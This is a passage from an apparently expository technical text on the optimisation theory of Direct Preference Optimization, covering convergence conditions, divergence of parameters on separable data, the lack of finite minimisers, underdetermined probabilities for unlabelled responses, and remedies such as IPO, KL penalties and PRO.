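Bounded variance can bring compactness back unnoticed. Suppose a dataset has two examples with losses θ² and 3θ². The gradient of a randomly drawn example then has variance 4θ², which no constant bounds unless θ is bounded too. A weaker condition, popular in later work, asks only that the expected squared size of the estimate be at most a constant plus a multiple of ‖∇F‖². Khaled and Richtárik prove that even this fails for some sums of two functions. Their replacement also allows a multiple of the excess loss F(θ) − inf F, and it follows from smoothness. Let F_i be the loss on example i, L_i its smoothness constant and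 L_max the largest of these. Applying the inequality from the descent lemma to each example and averaging gives, for a uniformly drawn example with gradient g,

E‖g‖² ≤ 2L_max(F(θ) − inf F) + 2L_max(inf F − average of inf F_i).

In DPO, the loss on any single comparison has infimum 0 if the two responses have different features. The last term is therefore 2L_max · inf F, which is zero when some direction ranks every comparison correctly. Only conflicting comparisons cause noise that persists at low loss.

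Under this condition, the expected gradient norm falls below ε within order ε^(−4) steps, which matches Ghadimi and Lan's rate. The bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps T, and Khaled and Richtárik control it by making the step size at most a constant over √T. They also fitted their condition and the older one to gradients measured in 500 steps of logistic regression with a non-convex penalty. Their condition fitted modestly better, with a mean squared error of 0.41 compared with 0.57 for the older one.

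*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* proves convergence in the same sense. Its theorems give the number of gradient evaluations and communication rounds needed to bring the expected squared gradient of the DPO loss below a target.

### From a small gradient to a low loss

For a convex loss, the descent lemma also gives claim 2 (the loss tends to its infimum), and again no minimiser has to exist. Pick any fixed parameter u to compare with. Expanding the square after a gradient step with η = 1/L, and using convexity and the guaranteed decrease in the loss, gives

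‖θ_(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η(F(θ_(t+1)) − F(u)).

Summing over T steps, and remembering that the loss never rises, leads to

F(θ_T) ≤ F(u) + ‖θ_0 − u‖²/(2ηT).

As T grows, the last term vanishes, so the limiting loss is no higher than F(u). Since u is arbitrary, the loss converges to inf F. The u that gives the best bound can move outwards as T increases. For the DPO pair at T = 1,000, choosing u with a margin of 65 guarantees a loss of at most 0.0068, and the actual loss is 0.00025. Choosing u at a distance of order log T is essentially how one gets Ji and Telgarsky's (log T)²/T rate for separable data.

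Non-convex losses need another assumption, such as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − min F) for some μ > 0 and all θ. Under this condition, Khaled and Richtárik prove that the expected loss of stochastic gradient descent converges to its minimum at a rate of 1/T. But they also assume that a minimum exists, and even f violates the inequality, because far to the right its gradient is about as small as its loss, which makes the squared gradient much smaller than the loss. For a neural policy, the general theory therefore guarantees only a small gradient, which can occur far from a good policy.

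### Diverging in a fixed direction

The descent lemma can also be used to prove that parameters diverge. Suppose the reference policy is log-linear and some vector u ranks all the data correctly, so that ⟨u, v_i⟩ > 0 for every feature difference v_i. Each comparison's gradient is a negative multiple of v_i, so ⟨u, ∇L_DPO(θ)⟩ is negative at every finite θ, and no stationary point exists. But the gradient tends to zero along the iterates, so any limit point would be stationary. The iterates therefore have no limit point, and their norm goes to infinity. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* makes essentially this argument without using convexity.

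The same paper identifies the direction in which the parameters go. In the notation of DPO, its main theorem becomes

θ_t − θ_ref = (log t/β) · ŵ + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ⟨ŵ, v_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every i. This is the maximum-margin solution known from support vector machines ("margin" here is the geometric distance of the data from a separating plane, not the DPO margin). The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log t. Late in training, comparison i pulls on the parameters with a weight of about e^(−z_i), where z_i is β times its DPO margin. Comparisons with the smallest z_i come to dominate the gradient, and the direction of θ_t − θ_ref settles into a combination of their feature differences.

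The direction of θ_t converges slowly. Let β = 1, θ_ref = 0, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 2). The shortest vector θ with v_1 · θ ≥ 1 and v_2 · θ ≥ 1 is (1, 0.5), so the ratio of the second coordinate of θ_t to the first should approach 0.5. With step size 1, the ratio is about 0.61 after a thousand steps and 0.55 after a million. For almost every dataset, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

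The limit direction also depends on the algorithm as well as the data. The paper points out that adaptive methods such as Adam change it, so the formula for ŵ does not apply to the optimisers that usually train language models. Even with plain gradient descent, the direction determines which response a log-linear policy ends up favouring, but the probabilities also depend on the parameter norm.

### Converge or go to infinity

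Without compactness or convexity, the parameters could fail to tend to a point (claim 3), either by running off to infinity or by staying bounded without converging. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) shows that for a large class of losses, the only possible failure is running off to infinity.

The class consists of *analytic* functions, which agree with their Taylor series near every point. DPO losses are analytic for log-linear policies and for networks built from analytic pieces, such as the GELU activation, but not for networks with the ReLU activation. The theorem also requires each step to lower the loss by at least a constant times ‖∇F(θ_t)‖ · ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖, and to leave θ unchanged if the loss does not change. Gradient descent on an L-smooth loss with step size 1/L satisfies both requirements, with constant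 1/2, by the descent lemma. The iterates then either converge to a single point or have norms that tend to infinity.

To see why, suppose the iterates have a limit point θ*, and shift the loss so that F(θ*) = 0. Near θ*, an analytic loss obeys the Łojasiewicz inequality ‖∇F(θ)‖ ≥ k|F(θ)|^a for some k > 0 and some a between 0 and 1 (a may be 0 but not 1). With the descent condition, this bounds the length of each step:

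‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ (2/(k(1 − a))) · (F(θ_t)^(1−a) − F(θ_(t+1))^(1−a)).

Summing these bounds cancels all but the first and last terms, so the total distance travelled from any late step t onwards is at most a constant times F(θ_t)^(1−a), which tends to zero. Once the iterates come close enough to θ*, the remaining steps are too short in total to carry them away, so they converge to it.

Without the Łojasiewicz inequality, bounded iterates would not be guaranteed to converge. Absil and colleagues give a counterexample, the "Mexican hat", in which a spiral gully winds infinitely often around a circle. The function has derivatives of every order but is not analytic on the circle. A sequence that descends along the gully satisfies their conditions and stays bounded, but it circles forever, and every point of the circle is a limit point. For an analytic loss, then, the proof of claim 3 uses a compact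 set only to rule out escape to infinity, which is essential for f.

Other assumptions can also keep the iterates bounded. Coercivity is enough if the loss never rises during the run. Absil and colleagues prove that, for an analytic loss, iterates that start close enough to a local minimum stay near it, even if it belongs to a continuum of equally good points. Both arguments rely on the loss falling at every step, which stochastic gradient descent does not ensure.

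### Bounded iterates in stochastic approximation

Stochastic approximation is the general theory of updates of the form

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η_t(h(θ_t) + noise),

with stochastic gradient descent as the case h = −∇F. Its convergence theorems commonly assume bounded iterates, and Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, describe proving that boundedness as a fundamental challenge.

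*The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) gives a well-known criterion based on the behaviour of h far from the origin, h_∞(θ) = lim h(cθ)/c as c → ∞. If the origin is a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium of the differential equation dθ/dt = h_∞(θ), then under standard conditions on h, the step sizes and the noise, the iterates stay bounded with probability 1. Borkar and Meyn assume that the noise has mean zero given the past. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to noise generated by a Markov chain, which is common in reinforcement learning.

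Log-linear DPO fails this test because its gradient is bounded. The norm of h is at most 2β, so h(cθ)/c tends to 0 and the equation becomes dθ/dt = 0, whose solutions stay where they start. The test is therefore inconclusive, even when conflicting comparisons give the loss a finite minimiser. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² changes h_∞(θ) to −λθ. Every solution then decays to the origin like e^(−λt), and the theorem applies.

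Coercivity can keep the parameters bounded without a penalty. Suppose F is L-smooth and non-negative, the noisy gradients have norm at most G (which is 2β here) and the step sizes have a finite sum of squares. By the descent lemma, the expected loss rises by at most LG²η_t²/2 at step t. Adding the sum of these bounds from step t onward to F(θ_t) gives a non-negative quantity that never increases in expectation, so it converges with probability 1 by the martingale convergence theorem. The loss therefore stays bounded along the run, and if F is coercive, so do the parameters.

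The radius obtained this way varies from run to run, and no fixed R covers every run. A run-dependent radius is enough for arguments about limit points, but it does not give the curvature constant c(R) that Yang, Xu and Lai need for their time-uniform bound. The argument also doesn't cover a constant step size, because the squared step sizes would have an infinite sum.

### When the loss is not globally smooth

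All of this requires a finite L. For log-linear DPO, L is provably finite, so Yang, Xu and Lai can allow any step size up to 1/β² when features have norm at most 1. For deep networks, L is generally not finite. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, observe that analyses of gradient descent with shrinking step sizes have relied on either global smoothness or bounded iterates, and that objectives in data science satisfy neither. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* argues that its qualitative conclusions should carry over to neural policies because the DPO loss keeps its structure. But that structure alone doesn't guarantee a finite L, and without a finite L or some substitute, the descent lemma doesn't apply.

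One substitute is smoothness on a *sublevel set*, the set of parameters whose loss is no higher than at the start. If the Hessian has norm at most L on this set, a gradient step of size 1/L cannot leave it. A step that left would have to pass through an exit point where the loss equals its starting value. The descent lemma rules this out, because the path up to that point lies inside the set and the lemma therefore puts the loss there strictly below the starting value. The same argument keeps every later step inside the set, so the earlier bound on the smallest gradient still holds, with the local L replacing a global one.

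The usual way to bound the Hessian on the sublevel set is to show that the set is compact, which follows when the loss is continuous and coercive. For example, suppose we add the penalty 0.005(a² + b²) to the loss log(1 + e^(−ab)) of the two-weight network from the previous section. From a starting loss of 0.7, the weights can never leave a ball of radius 11.8, and the curvature in that ball is below 37. Compactness here is proved from the loss rather than assumed, so the algorithm needs no projection.

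But a loss can have bounded curvature on an unbounded sublevel set. The exponential loss e^(−θ) has no global L, because its second derivative grows without limit as θ falls. However, that second derivative equals the loss, so it never exceeds its initial value as long as the loss doesn't increase. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* uses this bound to include the exponential loss in its theory, provided the step size is small enough for the starting loss.

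*(L0, L1)-smoothness* generalises the example. It requires

‖∇²F(θ)‖ ≤ L0 + L1‖∇F(θ)‖,

so curvature may be large where the gradient is large. The exponential loss satisfies it with L0 = 0 and L1 = 1, and θ⁴ with L0 = 12 and L1 = 3. Write G for the gradient norm at θ. Along a step of length at most 1/(2L1), the gradient can at most double and gain a further L0/L1, so the curvature there is at most 2(L0 + L1G). A gradient step with size 1/(2(L0 + L1G)) is short enough for this to apply, and it lowers the loss by at least G²/(4(L0 + L1G)). That decrease cannot exceed Δ = F(θ) − inf F, which gives

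G ≤ 4L1Δ + 2√(L0Δ).

The gradient and curvature are therefore bounded on every sublevel set, even if the set is not compact. The step size in this argument shrinks as the gradient grows, much as it does under gradient clipping.

Even this condition does not always hold for neural policies. In the two-weight network without the penalty, the curvature at a = 0 grows like b² but the gradient grows only like |b|, so no constants L0 and L1 satisfy the condition on the whole plane. Smoothness on sublevel sets also fails, because each set contains points with ab fixed and b arbitrarily large, where the curvature is unbounded.

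Particular runs can still behave well. If both weights start at the same positive value, gradient descent keeps them equal. The Hessian on the line a = b has norm at most 1/2, so the descent lemma holds along the path with L = 1/2. The gradient tends to zero while both weights grow without limit. The proof relies on the Hessian bound along this path, which depends on how the weights start. From a = 0 and b = 100, the curvature in a at the first step is already b²/4 = 2,500.

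## Does DPO have a finite solution, and does β keep it near the reference policy?

For a single comparison, the DPO loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Real datasets contain many comparisons, some of which conflict. Whether DPO has a finite solution depends on how they conflict, and the choice of β > 0 does not affect this.

### Disjoint pairs with one label each

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study n pairs of responses with one label per pair, where no response appears in two pairs. The policy has a separate parameter for every response. Since no two pairs share a parameter, the margins m_1, …, m_n can take any values independently, and the loss is

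L = (1/n) · Σ log(1 + e^(−βm_i)).

Every term is positive and tends to 0 as its margin grows. The infimum is therefore 0, and no finite parameters attain it. If the loss is at most δ, each term is at most nδ, which rearranges to

m_i ≥ (1/β) · log(1/(e^(nδ) − 1)).

The right-hand side goes to infinity as δ goes to 0, so for every β > 0, all n margins go to infinity along any sequence of policies whose loss approaches the infimum.

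Fisch and colleagues call the limiting policies global minimisers. These are the policies that give every rejected response probability zero and every preferred response a positive probability, however small. Since this description does not involve β, they conclude that β can limit the speed of training but not change which policies training approaches.

Even β's effect on speed differs from what one would expect of a penalty. The table shows the margin for one pair when gradient descent adjusts the margin directly, with step size 1.

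| Steps | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 22 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 92 | 457 |

In RLHF with a fixed reward, a smaller β moves the optimal policy further from the reference. Here, β also multiplies the gradient, so the run with β = 0.01 has moved least after a thousand steps, but it has moved by far the most after a million.

### When a minimiser exists

For a log-linear policy, with z_i = β(⟨θ, v_i⟩ − b_i) as before, the DPO loss has a finite minimiser exactly when no direction u satisfies ⟨u, v_i⟩ ≥ 0 for every comparison i and ⟨u, v_i⟩ > 0 for at least one.

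If such a u exists, moving along it from any θ lowers at least one term of the loss and raises none, so no θ can be a minimiser. Conversely, suppose that no such u exists, and consider only directions in the span of the v_i, since the loss is constant in directions orthogonal to it. Every unit vector u in the span then has ⟨u, v_i⟩ < 0 for some i. The unit sphere in the span is compact, so there is a constant c > 0 such that every u has ⟨u, v_i⟩ ≤ −c for some i. At distance r from the origin, some z_i is therefore at most −βcr plus a constant, so the loss grows at least linearly in r. The loss is thus coercive on the span and attains its minimum. The proof uses the compactness of the unit sphere but doesn't restrict θ.

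There may be no finite minimiser even when the data are not separable, because the direction u may leave some comparisons tied. For example, if one pair has conflicting labels and another, with its own parameters, has unanimous labels, the second pair's margin still goes to infinity.

For a policy with one parameter per response, we can draw the criterion as a graph, with an arrow from each preferred response to the response it beat. A finite minimiser exists exactly when every arrow lies on a directed loop. The differences in u around a loop sum to zero, so if none is negative, all are zero. If some arrow is on no loop, setting u to 0 for the loser and every response reachable from it, and to 1 for all other responses, ranks that comparison correctly and none incorrectly.

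Two opposite labels on the same pair form a loop, and so do three responses where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the three-response loop, all three margins are 0 at the minimum, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO cannot fit a cycle because score differences around a triangle always sum to zero. A finite solution can therefore be a sign that the model doesn't fit the data.

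By contrast, the data are more likely to be separable when a large model is trained on a small dataset. If v_1, …, v_n are linearly independent, the equations ⟨u, v_i⟩ = 1 have a common solution u that separates the data, whatever the labels are. Linear independence requires at least n parameters, but the data can be separable even with fewer. For example, if the labels are coin flips and the feature differences are in general position, n = 2d comparisons in d dimensions are separable with probability exactly one half.

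Language models usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons in their training data. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on comparisons from a dataset of 64,000 prompts, which is over 100,000 parameters per comparison. Having more parameters than comparisons doesn't guarantee independence, and a neural policy isn't log-linear. But the loss is positive at every finite θ for any architecture, so if a network can make all its training margins arbitrarily large, the infimum is 0 and no finite minimiser exists, even if the loss is non-convex.

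The same criterion applies to a linear reward model in the first stage of RLHF.

### How disagreement makes the margin finite

Suppose that many people label the same pair, and 10% of them prefer the other response. The loss for the pair is

−0.9 · log σ(βm) − 0.1 · log σ(−βm),

and its derivative with respect to m is β(σ(βm) − 0.9). The minimum is where σ(βm) = 0.9, so the optimal margin is m = log(9)/β. Wills and colleagues state the general version: if a fraction p of people prefer the first response, the best score difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite when p = 1.

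| Share of labels that disagree | Optimal margin at β = 0.1 | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.1 | 58 |
| 10% | 22 | 3.5 billion |
| 1% | 46 | 9 × 10^19 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

At β = 0.1 and 10% disagreement, the policy multiplies the reference odds of the preferred response over the other one by 9^10. This is a large change for a preference that one person in ten does not share, but it follows from the KL-penalised objective and not from an error in DPO's algebra. With a reward gap of log 9, the closed form for π* gives the same factor. β does act as intended in this case, since doubling it halves the log of that factor.

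The paper that introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), a DPO variant with a squared loss, makes an argument from the case where people never disagree. As Fisch and colleagues recount it, if people always prefer y_1 to y_2, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap. No finite β can offset that gap, so the optimal policy gives y_2 probability zero.

The labels for a pair of responses can be unanimous in a small sample even when the population is divided, and they are always unanimous when the pair has only one label. The population loss can therefore have a finite solution when the loss on the dataset has none. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves its uniqueness result for population preferences, with positive sampling weight on every response. With that weighting, if neither response in any pair always wins, arrows run both ways between every two responses, so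 the loops exist.

RLHF can avoid the infinite solution by stopping the reward model at finite scores. Fisch and colleagues point out that any real-valued reward model implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. DPO has no intermediate stage at which to bound the scores, because the policy is itself the reward model.

### Responses that nobody labelled

Even a finite optimal margin doesn't determine the policy. The loss depends on the policy only through the odds of y_w against y_l, so it does not change if both probabilities shrink by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the data contain only comparisons between A and B. The policies (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.0098, 0.0001, 0.9901) have the same margin, log 98, and so the same DPO loss at every β. The reverse KL from the reference is 0.63 for the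 first policy and 4.5 for the second, which moves nearly all the probability of A and B to C.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. Given any DPO minimiser, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability over other responses in any way, and still have a minimiser. The loss is flat in these directions, so its gradient has no component along them.

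The minimiser that training approaches depends on how responses share parameters. With one parameter per response, gradient descent on the A-B comparison raises θ_A and lowers θ_B equally, so A gains probability. Fisch and colleagues show that the outcome can be very different for a bag-of-words policy, which draws each token independently. Take three equally likely tokens a, b and c, and one comparison in which "ab" beats "ac". The two responses differ only in b and c, so training raises the score of b, lowers that of c by the same amount, and leaves that of a unchanged. The probability of "ab" starts at 11% and reaches 16% when the score of b exceeds that of c by 2. When the gap is 10, the probability of "ab" has fallen to 0.7%, and the unlabelled response "bb" has 98.7%.

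At β = 0.1, the loss at this point is still 0.31, and its derivative with respect to the margin is more than half its initial size, so training would continue in the same direction. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during such a run, but the probability itself can rise before it falls, as it does in this example.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a different counterexample that needs no infinite rewards. There are three responses, and the reference policy gives y_3 probability zero. The paper assumes that DPO has learned the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) almost correctly on y_1 and y_2, with mean squared error at most ε. This is more than DPO can normally guarantee, because comparisons identify only reward differences. Suppose both implicit rewards are too low by √ε. Their difference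 is exactly right, but the probabilities of y_1 and y_2 now sum to less than 1, so the rest must go to y_3. The reverse KL is then infinite, and the RLHF objective J is minus infinity.

If the two true rewards are zero and β = 0.1, an error of only 0.01 matters: when each implicit reward is too low by that amount, y_3 receives 9.5% of the probability. A softmax policy never gives a response exactly zero probability, so the KL cannot be infinite for a language model. But if the reference probability of y_3 is e^(−100), which is not unusual for a particular long text, the KL is still about 9.2.

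Song and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its reference probability. DPO's shortfall in J is then at most of order C√ε. For flexible policies over long responses, C can be enormous, so the bound guarantees little. Song and colleagues also construct the same failure for IPO, whose squared loss also depends only on differences.

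Guo and colleagues call the problem *likelihood underdetermination* and trace it to a regulariser inside the DPO loss. Let p be the fraction of people who prefer y_1 to y_2, and write z for β times the margin. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the expected loss on the pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½)z + [−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)].

The first term pushes z in the direction of the majority. The bracket acts as a regulariser because it is smallest at z = 0, where the odds match those of the reference policy. It doesn't involve p, so one could evaluate it on any pair of responses, labelled or not. If it covers every pair with positive weight, only π = π_ref minimises it. Ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the labelled pairs, so other policies can minimise it too.

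The infinite margins follow from the same formula. For a unanimous pair, the first term is −z/2, and the bracket grows like z/2 for large z. The two cancel, leaving the decaying tail of the logistic loss. Any weight above 1 on the bracket would put the minimum at a finite z.

### Remedies

A remedy might restore a finite solution, control the unlabelled responses, or both. The table covers the case of one unanimous pair and a policy with one parameter per response. In the second column, "finite" refers to the log-ratios, because adding the same constant to every parameter leaves the policy unchanged.

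| Change to DPO | Finite solution? | Control of unlabelled responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss (IPO) | Yes | No |
| Label smoothing | Yes | No |
| Quadratic penalty on θ − θ_ref | Yes | Yes, but loosely |
| Supervised term on the preferred response | No | Only by pushing them towards zero |
| Forward KL penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse KL penalty | Only if strong enough | Yes |
| Full regulariser | Yes, with enough weight | Yes, as a group |
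| Early stopping | No, but the run ends at a finite point | No |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the IPO loss as (βm − ½)², where m is the margin. Even when every label agrees, the optimal margin is finite, at 1/(2β), or 5 when β = 0.1. With 10% disagreement, it falls to 4, which multiplies the reference policy's odds by 55, compared with 3.5 billion for DPO. The survey also notes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

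Because of IPO's fixed target, adding a consistent preference can shrink the margin between two responses. Fisch and colleagues consider three responses where y_3 beats y_2 and y_2 beats y_1. At β = 0.1, IPO separates y_3 from y_1 by a margin of 10. Adding the observation that y_3 beats y_1 reduces this margin to 6.7, because the new comparison has its own target of 5.

Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with some probability s, which has the same effect on the loss as a fraction s of labels disagreeing with the majority on each comparison. The optimal margin is then finite, at log((1 − s)/s)/β, but for s = 0.1 and β = 0.1 it is again 22.

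The penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² keeps every minimiser within √(2 log 2/λ) of θ_ref, by the sublevel-set argument of the previous section. At λ = 0.01 this distance is 11.8, which for a log-linear policy with features of norm at most 1 still allows a response's probability to change by a factor of up to about 17 billion.

A forward KL penalty γ · KL(π_ref‖π_θ) controls the policy more precisely. Its derivative with respect to the parameter of response y is γ(π_θ(y) − π_ref(y)). The DPO loss doesn't depend on the parameter of an unlabelled response, so every unlabelled response keeps exactly its reference probability at the optimum. In the example with A, B and C, the margin is about 30 when γ = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Fisch and colleagues also find a finite optimum in a one-pair analysis that approximates the KL using only the labelled responses.

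Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, instead adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a reverse KL of 49 and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 69 and 44.4% for DPO. But this penalty doesn't always restore a finite solution. If there are only two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the reverse KL can never exceed log 2, however large the margin. At β = 0.1 with a penalty weight of 0.01, the penalty then adds at most 0.007 to the loss, and as the margin goes to infinity, the total loss approaches an infimum that no finite margin attains.

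Adding a supervised term, a multiple of −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the loss prevents the preferred response from losing all its probability. With one pair, though, both parts of the loss tend to zero as π_θ(y_w|x) tends to 1, so the parameters still diverge. The probabilities of unlabelled responses then fall toward zero instead of staying near their reference values. Guo and colleagues warn that extra signals like this may compromise the original aim of preference training.

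Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), by Guo and colleagues, groups all the unlabelled responses for a prompt into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. PRO therefore doesn't have to enumerate the unlabelled responses. Its regulariser then covers the pairs between this group and each labelled response, and a weight α multiplies the whole regulariser. A minimiser exists when α is large enough. For pairwise data, α ≥ 1/η² is enough, where η is the fraction of the regulariser's sampling distribution that falls on labelled responses.

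At α = 1/η², PRO is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which the hyper response wins half the time. In the graph of wins, these comparisons add arrows in both directions, so every labelled comparison lies on a loop. For one unanimous pair with reference probabilities of 0.001 for each response, β = 0.1 and η = ½, the optimal margin is 10.6. The preferred response ends at 16%, and the unlabelled responses together fall from 99.8% to 84%. PRO determines the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how it is divided among them.

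In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with DPO at β = 0.1 wrote much longer responses as training progressed, and its win rate fell. With PRO, response length and win rate stayed close to their first measurements. On another model, with β tuned separately for each method, PRO's pairwise version scored 6.06 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark, against 5.52 for DPO. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was almost the same as DPO's, at 19.6% against 19.8%, but its length-corrected win rate was higher.

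Fisch and colleagues report something similar for *reward distillation*, which trains the policy's implicit reward differences to match those of a separate reward model. The targets are finite, and the reward model can score any pair, so training can include unlabelled responses. Distillation beat DPO and IPO on summarisation data that favoured shorter responses. The forward KL penalty alone gave no benefit over distillation, so a finite optimum doesn't seem to be enough to make the policy good.

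Early stopping after t steps leaves a finite margin that grows like log t in the separable case, so the result depends on the stopping time, the step size and β. A single stopping time also can't suit every pair. In the bag-of-words analysis, the preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping early enough to protect such pairs may underfit the others.

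### What a compact set changes

For log-linear DPO on separable data, gradient descent does not converge in the sense of claim 3, because the parameters do not tend to a point. The policy can still converge (claim 4), because θ_t − θ_ref grows along the maximum-margin direction ŵ. If one response to a prompt has a higher score ⟨ŵ, ψ(x, y)⟩ than every other, its probability tends to 1. That response may be unlabelled, like "bb" above. Other limits attain the same infimum of the DPO loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one is reached.

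Restricting θ to a compact set guarantees a minimiser, but for separable data the minimiser lies on the boundary. If the set is a ball, changing its radius can alter the minimiser's direction as well as its size. For the two comparisons v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 2) from the previous section, with β = 1 and θ_ref = 0, the minimiser in a ball of radius 1 is about (0.67, 0.74), so the second coordinate is 1.1 times the first. At radius 10, the minimiser is about (8.7, 5.0) and the ratio is 0.57. The ratio tends to 0.5 as the radius goes to infinity. The choice of radius affects how strongly the policy favours one response over another.

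Proofs can leave this choice implicit in an assumption about the minimiser. *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to few-step generators, assumes that the population loss has a well-separated minimiser θ*, meaning that outside any neighbourhood of θ*, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least some positive amount. When the population's preference is unanimous, the two-response loss satisfies this assumption on [−R, R] with θ* = R, but it has no minimiser on the whole real line. Wills and colleagues instead clip the scores in their finite-sample bounds, which makes the permitted range explicit.

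A constraint can also weaken the argument for using DPO. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that constraints imposed during training can obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF with an optimal reward. In the two-response example with a unanimous label, the policy at θ = R is the RLHF optimum for a reward gap of βR, so the analyst's choice of radius sets a reward gap that the data did not determine.

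## What do bounded gradients guarantee, and do language models have them?

Some proofs assume a bounded gradient instead of bounded parameters. For log-linear policies, the gradient bound follows from bounded features, but for neural networks it generally doesn't hold.

### Log-linear policies

In log-linear DPO, the gradient for comparison i is −β(1 − σ(z_i))v_i. If the features have norm at most 1, v_i has norm at most 2. Since 1 − σ(z_i) is below 1, the gradient norm is bounded by G = 2β, as in the first section. The same argument gives a bound of 2 for a reward model that is linear in such features.

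In the policy stage of RLHF, the gradient of the average reward for a log-linear policy is the covariance between the reward and the features. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses, so rewards between −B and B give a bound of B. The gradient of the KL term is the covariance between log(π_θ/π_ref) and the features. This is also bounded if there are finitely many responses and π_ref gives each a positive probability, because p(log p)² stays bounded as a probability p goes to zero. The bound grows with the size of the logarithm of the smallest reference probability, which can be large for long texts.

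A policy gradient can be small even when the policy is far from optimal. If a policy almost always produces responses with the same reward, the gradient of the average reward is close to zero, even if a rare response would score far higher.

### Networks and long responses

For any differentiable policy, the gradient of the DPO loss on one comparison is

−β(1 − σ(βm)) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

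The sigmoid factor is still between 0 and 1, but the bracket has no general bound. In the two-weight network with loss log(1 + e^(−ab)), the bracket is the vector (b, a), which can be arbitrarily long. At a = 0 and b = 100, the loss is log 2, the same as at the origin, but the gradient has norm 50 instead of 0. One gradient step with step size 1 takes a to 50 and the margin from 0 to 5,000. In log-linear DPO with β = 1, a gradient step with the same step size can change a margin by at most 4.

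The bound on the DPO gradient grows with response length because log π_θ(y|x) is a sum over tokens. Let γ bound the norm of the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the scores that go into the softmax) with respect to the parameters. Each token then contributes a gradient of norm at most √2 · γ, and the DPO gradient has norm at most 2√2 · β · |y| · γ, where |y| is the length of the longer response. At β = 0.1 this bound is 14γ for 50 tokens and 141γ for 500. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the token gradients point the same way. A reward model that gives one score to a whole response has no such sum over tokens.

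*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantities to bound the DPO gradient for one prompt by 8β · |y| · γ · V^(1/3), where V is the variance of the model's preference probability, σ(βm), over pairs of responses drawn from π_θ. The paper concludes that prompts with low V can produce only small updates. The factor V^(1/3) seems to need assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. DPO normally starts at π_θ = π_ref, where every preference probability is 50%, so V = 0 and the bound is zero. But the gradient there is not zero; in the two-response instance it is −1/2. The factor |y| · γ doesn't have this problem, but it gives no global constant because γ depends on θ.

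*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that, for every θ, the gradient of a single step's log-probability has a mean squared norm of at most ζ². This is weaker than a uniform bound on the gradient. The mean is over responses drawn from the current policy. Under that policy, each step's gradient has mean zero given the preceding steps, so the cross terms between steps average to zero and the mean squared norm for a response of H steps is at most Hζ². Without this cancellation, the bound would be H²ζ².

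Offline DPO doesn't draw its comparisons from the current policy, though, so for a network, a condition on the policy's own responses can hold even when the gradient of the DPO loss is large. In the two-weight network at a = 1 and b = 10, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy gives the second response a probability of 0.000045. Over the policy's own responses, the root-mean-square gradient of the log-probability is 0.07. If someone prefers the second response, the gradient of the DPO loss on that comparison has norm 10.

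### What a bound gives

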